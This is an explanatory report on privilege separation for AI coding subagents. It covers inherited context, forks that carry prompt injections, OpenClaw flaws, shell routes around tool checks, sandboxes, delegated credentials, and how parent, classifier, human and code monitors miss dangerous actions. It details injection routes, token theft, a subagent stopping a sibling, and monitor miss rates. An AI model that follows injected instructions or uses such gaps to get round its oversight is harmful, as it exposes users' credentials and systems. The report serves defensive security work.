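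Attenuation requires a subagent's tools to be a subset of its parent's (C ⊆ P). The default meets this requirement because it gives the subagent a full copy of the parent's tools. But it violates Premise 1, which requires the subagent to have only tools its task needs (C ⊆ N), because four of the copied tools are unnecessary. Attenuation keeps authority from growing as tasks pass down a chain of agents, but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, someone has to specify N at each step, and the harness has to grant only the tools in both P and N.

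For this task, the developer can do so by writing an allow list with one entry. If the subagent has to find the cause of the crash, N is harder to state. The subagent may need to run the failing test, which requires a shell, so P ∩ N = {read, shell}. That is still three tools fewer than the default, but with a shell on the developer's machine, the subagent can edit the repository without the editing tool, and can deploy if it finds the token. It can therefore do more than the tool names indicate. Anthropic's own example of a read-only code reviewer has no tools for writing or editing but has the shell.

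A tool list can also be too short. If the role needs the company's issue tracker and the parent has no access to it, P ∩ N leaves the tracker out and the task fails. OpenSSH handles this by letting the worker request what it lacks from the monitor, but whether that solves the problem depends on the other premises.

### Fresh and forked context

A subagent can also gain authority from text in its context window. It can use a password there as it would a credential it was issued, and an instruction there can change what it does with its tools.

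In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent's context starts with its own instructions, the parent's task message, a snapshot of the repository's state and the project's CLAUDE.md files, where developers keep standing instructions for the agent. It does not include the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. For the Explore and Plan subagents, Claude Code also leaves out the CLAUDE.md files and the snapshot, mainly to save time and money.

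A fork, by contrast, is a subagent that starts with the parent's entire conversation, instructions and model. It skips both filters, so it has exactly the same tools as the parent. The name comes from the Unix fork call that OpenSSH uses to create its worker. That call likewise copies any secrets in the parent's memory.

Anthropic gives two reasons for forking. The first is that some tasks need so much background that a subagent with only a short task message would be of little use. The second is cost. Model providers cache the processed form of a prompt and can reuse it for a later request that begins with the same text. A fork's first request begins exactly as the parent's did, so it is cheaper than a fresh subagent that has to read the same material. Forking has this advantage only if the subagent needs that material. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's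 forum, a Codex user reports that 360 subagents that each copied a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance as 352 subagents in a new session.

OpenSSH's developers moved away from copying memory when they split the server into separate programs, but coding agents are moving towards it. Claude Code began to let the model start forks on its own in interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.232, and has done so by default everywhere since version 2.1.302. A spawn call that names no type still produces a fresh subagent rather than a fork, and a developer can forbid forks with one deny rule.

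Newer versions of Codex do seem to fork by default. According to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026), the child receives the full history if the parent omits the fork_turns parameter from the spawn call. The forum thread gives the same account, based on Codex's source code, and adds that Codex drops the parent's reasoning and tool-call traces from the copy.

Codex's default, a full-history fork, also affects tools because it rejects any attempt to give the child a different agent type, which is where a developer would have put the read-only setting. Vaughan calls the resulting error the most common problem people meet when they use the feature in production. In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a user reports that sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra offered a spawn tool with only three fields (the task's name, the message and fork_turns), so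 the parent couldn't request a different agent type at all.

Caching may also be a reason not to give a fork fewer tools than its parent. The tool definitions are part of the prompt, so a fork with a shorter tool list would no longer begin with the same text as its parent and would lose the caching discount. But a harness could keep the full list and refuse calls to certain tools. Claude Code already does this for a fork at the nesting limit, which still has the spawning tool on its list but gets an error when it calls it. A harness could block mail or deployment tools the same way and still use the parent's cached prompt, but the fork would still have access to any secrets in the parent's conversation.

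### Secrets and hostile instructions in the copy

If a developer pastes a customer's password into the conversation and the assistant later reads a web page containing a prompt injection, a fork inherits both. It could then leak the password or follow the injected instructions.

The password leaks only if an attacker gains control of the fork and the fork can send data out. A fork that has the parent's mail tool and reads the stranger's bug report meets both conditions as soon as the injection works. Removing either the password or the mail tool from the fork would prevent the leak by this route.

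A fork that inherits its parent's context also inherits any web page injection in it, which can take over the fork even if its own task is harmless and it reads nothing untrusted itself. OpenSSH mostly avoids this problem by forking early. The monitor forks the worker when the server has read only the line in which the client identifies its software. A parent agent typically forks in the middle of a task, after it has read web pages and tool outputs, so it may pass on an injection that it has so far ignored.

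Copied secrets are also easier to handle than copied instructions. A developer often knows what a secret looks like, can search for it before it is copied, and can change the password afterwards. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will treat a paragraph as an instruction.

Harmless instructions can cause problems when a child inherits them. Trellis, an add-on that gives coding agents standing instructions, told Codex to wait for the subagents it had spawned. A forked child could read the parent's records of spawning subagents, apply the rule to itself and wait for its own completion, with a time limit of eight minutes in the reported case. This account conflicts with the forum thread, because here the child sees some of the parent's tool calls, but the two may describe different versions. Trellis fixed the problem by requiring every spawn call to specify that the child receives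 none of the parent's history.

Starting a subagent fresh reduces both dangers but does not remove them. The parent writes the task message and may copy a password or a hostile sentence into it. The subagent also receives the CLAUDE.md files unless the developer excludes them. A subagent with persistent memory keeps a notes file, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is shorter, are added to its instructions the next time it starts. A compromised subagent could write an instruction there for its later runs to follow. Anthropic recommends keeping these notes with the project, where version control can share them with colleagues, so those later runs might be on other people's machines.

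### Four flaws demonstrated in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues built a formal model of inheritance between agents and then looked for violations of it in real software. They assume that an attacker already controls one agent and ask how far the damage spreads. Their model has three invariants, which are conditions that a correct harness should never break.

The first concerns termination: an agent may stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent. The second concerns memory. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) the child's, then

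- m(b) ⊆ m(a) if the child's declared mode is to inherit everything
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) if it inherits a part, where σ(a, b) is the part the parent selected
- m(b) = ∅ if it inherits nothing

The third invariant concerns resources and requires that Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the child's role and τ gives the tools and services authorised for that role. It is close to Premise 1, provided that τ lists only what the role needs. The second invariant is weaker than Premise 1, because a child that openly inherits everything can never violate it, even if its task requires little of the parent's memory.

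They tested OpenClaw version 3.13 in a container, mostly with default settings, although they enabled command-line access. They demonstrated four flaws:

- **Unrestricted memory inheritance.** The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it spawn a subagent to tell jokes about history, changed the file and said "popcorn" to the subagent. It read out the new contents, though nobody had told it about the rule or the file.
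- **No control of resources.** They planted a program disguised as an MP3 file and told a subagent to make it executable, run it and add it to the list of programs that start at login. The subagent did all three, and the program ran again after a reboot. OpenClaw did not block any step or ask for confirmation.
- **Diverging memory.** The main agent checked that a shared file contained the word SAFE and recorded this result. Meanwhile a subagent changed the file to COMPROMISED. Neither agent learned what the other had done, and the record of a successful check remained.
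- **Termination of a sibling.** The main agent started one subagent to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and another to update it every ten seconds. The researchers told the first to stop the second, and it did.

The paper derives a worse variant of the third flaw from the model. If somebody deletes an injection from the parent's context, a child spawned before the deletion still has its own copy and may act on it.

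The popcorn test does not prove that the child received the parent's full state, including the chat history, as Cai and colleagues conclude. OpenClaw's documentation describes separate sessions for parent and child. However, OpenClaw agents also save information that the model selects to files or a database, and the harness gives every child some of the parent's workspace files. The rule could therefore have reached the child through a saved file rather than a copied conversation. The effect on the user is the same either way, but a harness that copied no conversation might still produce it.

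Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and all five reproduced the core behaviour. The paper gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so the tests show that the attacks are possible but not which model is safest. In the MP3 and Bitcoin tests, the researchers gave the orders to the subagent themselves. An outside attacker would have to get the subagent to obey the same orders when they appear in a web page or a bug report, and some models resist this much better than others. The conclusion that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement is therefore too strong as a claim about how often attacks succeed, but it is right about the harness, which would have let the program run regardless of which model made the request.

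Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Hermes. In both, a subagent exists only for one task and starts from a prompt written for its role, so it inherits less of the parent's context, and the route by which one Bitcoin agent stopped the other does not exist. Memory can still diverge. Neither harness enforces a list of tools for each role, although Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to missing features. This is fair, but the lack of those features still protects the system until someone adds them, and OpenSSH's worker is safe for a similar reason.

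### The capability registry

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry, a part of the harness that records what each subagent may do. When a parent spawns a child, it registers the child's tools and powers according to its role. The parent can register only what it holds itself, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The harness then checks every tool call against the entry and refuses any that it doesn't allow. In the MP3 test, the joke-teller or log reader would have no shell in its entry, so the first shell command would fail.

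A subagent receives only the tools that its parent is permitted to use and that are also listed in the registry entry for its role. The registry enforces this limit. A prompt injection can't enlarge the entry, because the registry is ordinary code that doesn't take the conversation as input. OpenSSH's dispatch table is similar in this respect.

The paper argues for the registry but reports no implementation, so the "fix" that follows each attack describes what the registry would do. The paper also states, without proof, a theorem that no subagent can exceed its entry. The theorem adds little to the definition, because if every call passes through a check that permits only listed tools, then only listed tools run. It doesn't cover the difficult parts, which are writing the list for each role and making the list describe what a tool can really do. The Bitcoin case shows the second problem.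 Cai and colleagues say the termination came from the agent's reasoning and not from a separate command to kill an agent, yet an agent can act only through some tool. If that tool is a shell, the registry receives a permitted shell command and has to determine that its effect is to stop a sibling agent.

The paper proposes two further mechanisms for memory. The first splits the parent's memory into segments labelled by sensitivity (public, task-local or privileged) and copies to the child only those its role is cleared to see. This would keep the customer's password from the log reader if the segments are labelled correctly, but the paper leaves the question of correct labelling to future work. The mechanism is less suited to hostile instructions. A web page that anyone can read is public, so the injection in it would get the lowest label and pass to every child. To stop it, the harness would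 also need to label each segment by who wrote it and withhold strangers' text from children that don't need it.

The other mechanism is a shared log in which the parent records that it has changed or revoked something. A child checks the log before relying on what it remembers. A compromised child might not check, and the paper accepts that the child's response could depend on the model's reasoning. It suggests a stronger variant in which the harness refuses to save any result based on an outdated version.

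### Training a parent to grant less

All of this assumes that somebody knows N. When a parent creates subtasks as it works, no developer can write the list in advance, so the parent is the obvious choice to write it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains models to do this. For each subtask, the parent must name a pair (F, T), where F is the set of files the subagent may open and T is the set of tools it may use.

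Ordinary training data is a poor guide to these sets. A record of a successful task shows which files a subagent opened, but not which ones it needed. The paper takes the missing information from Agent Skills, packages of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. The method has four steps:

1. A model (GLM-5.2) reads a Skill and writes a concrete task, along with a step-by-step procedure that states which tools and files each step requires.
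2. A teacher agent carries out the task with the procedure in front of it, delegates some of the steps and states the permissions for each subagent, which the environment enforces.
3. A separate run of the model judges the result without seeing the procedure. It rejected 1,542 of 4,413 records, most often because the finished work was wrong or incomplete.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the remaining 2,871 records and train a smaller model on them, so that it has to infer the permissions from the task alone.

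They tested the trained models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which a main agent creates subagents and assigns their tools and files. Precision here is the share of what the parent granted that the subtask actually called for. These are the results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including versions trained on two existing collections of agent data:

| Training | Tool precision | Workspace precision | Tasks completed |
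| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Procedures from Skills | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Chain-of-Agents data | 55.2% | 22.4% | 48.1% |
| ToolMind data | 42.3% | 24.1% | 46.5% |

The model that granted less access also completed more tasks. Training on the two other collections led the model to finish slightly more tasks but grant permissions more loosely than before, as would be expected if records of success contain no penalty for unnecessary grants. The written procedures matter most for files. When the teacher worked without them, workspace precision was 38.3%, barely above that of the untrained model.

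One benchmark task is to determine whether satellite images support a reported boundary change. The untrained parent gave its image analyst subagent the whole imagery folder and three tools, for reading, searching text and finding files. The trained parent gave it only two image files, one metadata file and the reading tool. It limited access just as narrowly for the subagents that checked the survey and the legal definition. The trained parent completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained parent completed four.

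These are small models, and larger ones may grant permissions better without special training. But even after training, about two fifths of the workspace access that the parent granted was unnecessary. The more serious limit for security is that the benchmark includes no attacker. The parent chooses permissions after reading whatever is in its context, so a sentence in the bug report claiming that the log reader must be able to deploy might persuade it to grant that permission. OpenSSH's developers, by contrast, fixed the worker's privileges before any stranger connected.

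A harness could let the parent narrow the child's tools without letting it go beyond a list set by the developer. Let R be the list that a developer has fixed for the role and G what the parent grants for this subtask. The harness gives the child P ∩ R ∩ G. A well-trained parent makes this set smaller than any general list could, and even a misled parent can't add anything outside R. The spawn call must let the parent specify G. In Claude Code, the tool list belongs to the subagent's definition, so the parent mostly chooses among lists that somebody wrote earlier. The three-field spawn tool reported for GPT-5.6 has no field for a list of tools.

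## Credentials, shell access and operating-system isolation

A subagent that has to run the failing test needs a shell as well as a tool for reading files. Under Premise 2, a subagent with only these two tools should have to ask the parent to send mail or deploy. But with an ordinary shell it can often do both itself, because the harness's tool list doesn't apply to programs that the shell starts.

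### What a shell command can reach

Suppose the bug report tells the reader to run a short "diagnostic" script before the test, and the subagent obeys. Like any command in that shell, the script runs with the developer's permissions, so it can use:

- Environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that an agent session inherits the developer's keys for Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon's cloud in this way, and that a command started by the agent can read them.
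- Files in the developer's home directory, including SSH keys and saved passwords.
- The network, including internal servers that trust the developer's machine.
- Files that other programs will run later, such as the shell's startup file or a git hook, a script that git runs at certain moments.

If the deployment token is in an environment variable, the script can use it to send the attacker's code to the deployment service without going through the deployment tool or the parent. The service accepts the request because the token is valid.

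A harness can inspect a command before running it, but the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that forbids writing to a directory. Claude Code applies the rule to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, but a script that opens the files itself can still write there.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) found the same gap in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It looked in coding agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 had none, and most of the missing ones were protections. Thirteen experiments on the three products then showed that access checks were built into individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused succeeded when made through the shell.

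Two other results are relevant to Premise 2. All three products store a record of the conversation, and they accepted a forged entry in it as a user message when resuming a session. A subagent that can write to that record could therefore give its parent instructions that appear to come from the user. Stopping a task could also leave its process running, so the attacker's script might continue after the subagent that started it has ended. The experiments test whether a boundary exists, not how often the model fails to resist an attack, but a boundary that depends on the model resisting can't contain a subagent that is already compromised.

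### Flaws in the harness

Even for tools the harness controls, the tool list is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited that code in OpenClaw. OpenClaw passes a request through a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher and a permission check, all of which run with the user's full privileges. A bug in any of them can expose everything, as a bug in sshd's parsing code could before OpenSSH split the server.

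OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Researchers recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of them and sorted these into five categories: prompt handling, tool execution, permissions and isolation, network communication, and authentication. The most common flaw was an authorisation check that an attacker could bypass, with 77 advisories. Path traversal, where a crafted file name leads outside the intended directory, had 31, and command injection had 30. In the advisories, 146 of the flaws have a severity rating of high or critical.

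Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for two programs that scan source code, using only the 229 advisories published before April, and tested them on the 217 later ones. These are the shares of later flaws that each scanner detected:

| Scanner | Standard rules | With the new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring is generous because a scanner gets credit for flagging anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated line. On OpenClaw's current code, the new rules raised 3,473 alarms in one scanner and 3,756 in the other. The researchers checked 50 of these alarms by hand, and 6 were correct.

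The advisories are better evidence than the scanner. They document hundreds of flaws, disclosed over three and a half months, in the code that is supposed to control the agent. But they all come from one project, so they don't show how common such flaws are in other harnesses.

### One sandbox for the whole session

An operating system can enforce limits on a running program even if the harness wrongly allows the command. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that uses such limits, but the sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, the limits also cover every program that a command starts. In the sandbox, the diagnostic script could write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the developer has added. It would have no direct network connection, and a proxy outside the sandbox would forward its traffic only to approved domains. The sandbox also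 blocks changes to git hooks and most of Claude Code's configuration.

By default, the script could still read almost the whole machine, including credential files. The developer has to list the files to hide from shell commands, and listing them doesn't hide them from Claude Code's file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox. MCP servers on the same machine also run outside it.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, the model can request to run the command again without it. The user normally has to approve this, but in bypassPermissions mode the command runs immediately. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has chosen otherwise, whereas OpenSSH 10.4 stops the server in that situation.

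The larger problem for privilege separation is that Claude Code's subagents run in the same process as the parent and use the same sandbox configuration. If the user approves a domain for the rest of the session because the parent needs it, a subagent's commands can reach it too. The parent and its subagents can also write to the same project directory, so a compromised subagent could alter a build script that the parent later runs. The shared sandbox has to permit everything the parent needs, which is the same weakness Provos and colleagues saw in confining sshd from outside.

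Codex offers somewhat more separation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on by default, has no network access and typically limits the agent to the current workspace. Programs that Codex starts, such as git or a test runner, inherit the same limits. So when a read-only setting for one type of subagent takes effect, the operating system also applies it to that subagent's shell.

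Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* explains that agents share an environment if the developer gives them the same identifier. The environment lasts seven days from its last use, so an agent could find a file that a compromised agent left there days earlier.

Sharing is also usual in software libraries for building agents. *Quine* (2026) points out that these libraries keep all their agents as objects inside one process, so the hardware doesn't separate one agent's memory from another's. It proposes running each agent as an ordinary operating-system process instead.

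### A separate environment for each subagent

The operating system can give a parent and its subagent different permissions only if it can tell them apart. OpenSSH gives its worker a separate process and user account. A harness could do the same for a subagent, or use a stronger boundary:

| Boundary | What separates the subagent | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate user account | File permissions | Files open to every account, and usually the network |
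| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Container with gVisor | A program that handles most system calls before they reach the kernel | Flaws in gVisor, and a small part of the kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine |

Anthropic compares the last three in its guide to secure deployment. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a lightweight system for running them, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A single model call often takes longer than that, so startup time is no reason to put several subagents in one virtual machine.

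The developer could use the options in the same guide to run the log reader in a container with no network connection. The container would hold the bug report and a read-only copy of the source files that the test needs. Copying those files is safer than giving the subagent read-only access to the real project directory, which may contain credentials it could read. The container would keep temporary files in memory, so they would disappear when it stops.

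The container's only connection to the outside would be a socket to a proxy on the host, much like the socket between OpenSSH's worker and monitor. If the harness runs inside the container, its calls to the model must also go through this socket. The proxy has to allow those calls and should refuse everything else.

If the subagent has to edit the code, an overlay file system can store its changes in a separate layer, so the parent's files stay the same until somebody accepts the changes. This closes the kind of shared-file route that the attacker is thought to have used at Cline.

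*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a working setup like this. It runs OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent in separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own capabilities, and the three agents talk through a chat server in another sandbox. A person sets up these agents in advance, but a harness that spawns subagents during a task would have to create the sandboxes itself and decide what to put in each.

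### Using a token without holding it

An isolated subagent may still need to make an authenticated call. The failing test might have to download a component from the company's private package registry, which requires a token. If the token were inside the container, any script there could copy it. A credential broker avoids this by running outside the container, adding the token to approved requests and returning only the result. OpenSSH's monitor similarly signs with a key that the worker can't read.

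Claude Code's sandbox can do this for shell commands through a feature called masking:

1. The command finds a meaningless placeholder where the token would normally be.
2. It sends its request, with the placeholder, to the proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks whether this host may receive this token.
4. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

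The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, and decryption requires an experimental setting. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from their contents, so the proxy also has to compute a new signature with the real key. This signs the request without giving the command the key.

Masking can also fail without blocking access to a file. A developer can give a pattern that marks its secret part, but if the pattern matches nothing, the command can by default read the whole file unmasked, including any secret.

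OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends a broker, and warns that keeping a secret in a secrets manager doesn't help if the harness then copies it into the agent's environment. One key has to stay inside OpenAI's sandbox, where code written by the agent can read it, but that key can only connect environments to the service. Anthropic similarly uses a proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and supplies narrower credentials for use inside it.

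A broker prevents theft of the token but does not by itself prevent its misuse. If the broker adds the deployment token to any request for the deployment service, a compromised subagent can deploy without having the token. The subagent can also send data to any domain that the proxy allows. Allowing all of github.com, for example, might let it post the company's code to the attacker's repository. The broker therefore needs to identify which subagent sent each request and check what the parent has delegated to it.

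### Delegated credentials

Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a door key. A delegated credential is a token made for one subagent and one task, with five restrictions:

- It expires soon, perhaps after ten minutes.
- It permits only what the task needs, such as downloading from one registry.
- It works only for the program that received it.
- Anyone who passes it on can narrow it but not widen it.
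- The issuer can cancel it, together with every credential derived from it.

Cryptography can enforce the fourth restriction without trusting the subagent. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, use a function called HMAC, which computes a fingerprint of some data with a secret key. Let K be the service's key and r₁, r₂ and so on the restrictions. The service issues a token with the signature

s₀ = HMAC(K, token's identifier)

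and each new restriction changes the signature to

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Whoever holds s₁ can add a second restriction by computing s₂. The subagent that receives s₂ can't compute s₁ from it, so it can't remove that restriction. The service uses K to recompute the whole chain and rejects the token if the result differs from s₂.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask whether current systems provide such credentials. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and set five goals. They checked these against three libraries for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), the authorisation rules of MCP, and existing security standards. Their scores are for eight more detailed requirements, which correspond to the goals roughly as follows:

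| Goal | The three libraries | MCP | Standards that can supply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority | No | Partly | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere | No | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Somebody can revoke a compromised agent's authority promptly | No | Unclear | Several, but only partly |
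| Every privileged action is traceable to a chain of delegation | No | Partly | Token Exchange, Macaroons and Biscuit for the chain; none for a full log |

OAuth is the usual protocol for giving one web service limited access to another, and Token Exchange extends it. Biscuit is a token format similar to Macaroons. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key that the token's holder must prove it has. The paper lists MCP's support for revocation as partial in one table and absent in another, so it is unclear which is correct.

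Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. All three libraries leave authorisation to the developer, so the result may not hold for a system built by a careful one. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 public MCP servers offered tools without authentication.

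Since no existing standard covers all five goals, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that combines several standards. A person's login provides the first credential. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived credential for the recipient. It also checks every tool call without consulting a model and logs the chain of delegation.

The broker withstood eleven kinds of attack and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 if it had an unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

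The fall from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks because the scenarios gave each subagent a task of one or two actions, and the broker permitted only those actions. The result confirms that the program works, but doesn't show whether a developer could describe a real task so narrowly. The test used no live model and treated each action as a pair of a tool and a resource. A shell command doesn't fit that format, since one permitted command can perform many actions.

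The paper also says that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but this is true only if the attacker wants something outside the subagent's grant. If a subagent is allowed to publish packages, the broker will let it publish a malicious one. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the test code.

One attack did succeed, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected: the attacker used a token stolen from another agent and presented that agent's identity. Tying a token to its holder therefore helps only if the system can reliably identify the holder, which they assume it can. In Claude Code, a service that identifies programs by their process would treat the parent and its subagents as one program, so a token tied to that program would work for all of them. Delegated credentials depend on the isolation described above because a subagent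 needs its own process, container or virtual machine to have its own identity.

### An early test of isolation between LLMs

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tests separation in a system where an LLM uses apps from outside developers. In an ordinary system, one LLM reads the descriptions and results of all the apps, so a hostile email could make it take documents from the user's cloud drive. IsolateGPT gives each app its own LLM and environment, called a spoke. A trusted program, the hub, passes the user's requests to the right spoke and carries defined messages between spokes. Apps need the user's permission to work together.

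The hostile email would then reach only the email app's LLM, which has no direct access to the drive. Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had no isolation, using case studies and attacks from an existing benchmark. They report that IsolateGPT stopped attacks in which one app tried to steal data or change another's behaviour. It also completed the same tasks as the version without isolation in tests with no app, one app or several. Isolation increased the time taken by less than 30% for 75.73% of the queries.

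The isolated spokes have to hold more user data than OpenSSH's worker, because an app often needs personal details or earlier parts of the conversation to be useful. Wu and colleagues also note that natural-language messages are harder to clean automatically than calls through a precisely defined programming interface.

The log reader's socket presents the same difficulty. With a correctly built container, the stranger's script can't read the deployment token, reach the company's servers or alter a file that the parent will later run, unless it exploits a flaw in the container or the kernel. Premise 2 then holds, because the subagent can affect the rest of the machine only through its socket. But the subagent still has to send its report through that socket. The operating system can check which container sent the report and how long it is, but not whether its advice is honest.

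## Who acts as the monitor, and how it checks requests

The monitor receives the log reader's requests through a socket and decides which ones to carry out. Premise 3 requires a fixed list of requests that the monitor can check against its own facts. In OpenSSH the monitor is a short program, but in an agent system it could be the parent LLM, a classifier model, a person or code in the harness.

### Four possible monitors

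In most harnesses the parent LLM acts as the monitor by default, because the subagent's report goes straight into its context. The parent knows the task well, and may notice that fixing a crash shouldn't require mailing out a customer list. But it knows little about the subagent's work except what the subagent wrote. If the subagent blames an outdated component, the parent has to accept that explanation or repeat the work it delegated. The parent also reads the attacker's words while deciding whether to allow a request, and may be persuaded by them.

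In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested how well models enforce a rule in their prompt. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times, with an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure counts "ask for confirmation" as a yes because it assumes the agent would approve its own request, so it would be lower if an attentive person answered. The models were also inconsistent. Even at temperature zero, which is meant to minimise randomness, the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, so seeing such a monitor refuse a request once doesn't establish that it will refuse it again.

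A developer can use a separate classifier model as the monitor and withhold most of the attacker's text from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose and the tool outputs. Removing the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and removing the tool outputs takes out the text where injections usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords online and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives the attempted call without the file and compares it with what the user asked for. Without the tool outputs, however, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If a command cancels a particular job, for example, it can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it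 up.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent, such as taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A later test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, which is closer to the case of a compromised subagent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the developers gave the classifier more facts to check against, such as whether a repository is public.

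Claude Code also runs this classifier when a parent delegates a task and when the result comes back. The check on delegation can refuse the task. It is necessary because the parent's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent, so whatever the parent asks for looks authorised. When the task finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but it can only attach a warning to the result, which the parent still reads.

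Only a person can check whether they want an action done, but people stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. Still, real users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people can monitor a few large decisions reasonably well but not hundreds of small ones.

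Code in the harness can check names, paths, counts, the order of events and exact bytes. Claude Code already checks each tool call in a fixed order: hooks (the developer's own scripts), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback function in the developer's program. According to Anthropic, a refusal by a hook or a deny rule holds even in bypassPermissions mode. A check in the callback is much weaker, because any earlier step can approve the call without running the callback.

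Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a monitor of this kind that also tracks how information moves between agents. A developer labels each agent, tool and database, and fixed rules allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, depending on the path that led to it. No attack succeeded in their benchmarks, which included confused-deputy attacks between agents. But the rules work only on labels, so they can't distinguish good patches from bad ones.

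| Monitor | What it can check | What it takes on trust | Can someone audit it like a small program? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent LLM | Whether a request fits the task | The subagent's account of its work | No, and its answers vary between runs |
| Classifier model | Whether an action fits the user's messages | Where the values in the action came from | No, but testers can measure its error rates |
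| Person | Whether they want the result | The description on the screen | No, and attention falls with each prompt |
| Code in the harness | Types, paths, counts, order and exact bytes | The meaning of any free text | Yes |

Only code meets Premise 3 as OpenSSH does, and only for requests that somebody has written down in advance.

### A dispatch table for the log reader

GitHub runs a system with such a list. In its Agentic Workflows, an agent with read-only permissions can request changes only as typed records, and GitHub carries them out in separate jobs after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents more than fifty types of request, such as creating an issue or adding a label. A developer enables the few that a workflow needs, and most are limited to one use per run by default. They can also fix some arguments, such as which issue the agent may comment on. GitHub's *Under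 the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub designed the system on the assumption that the agent will try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions".

A similar list would work for the log reader. Suppose its job is to find the cause of the crash and suggest a fix. It has a shell inside a container with no network. The container starts without the bug report or any source code, so the subagent has to request both from the harness.

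| Request | What the monitor checks | Uses | Once the report is open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GET_SOURCE(module) | The developer has listed this module for crash reports | 3 | Withdrawn |
| GET_PACKAGE(name) | The project's lock file, which records exact package versions, includes this package | 1 per package | Withdrawn |
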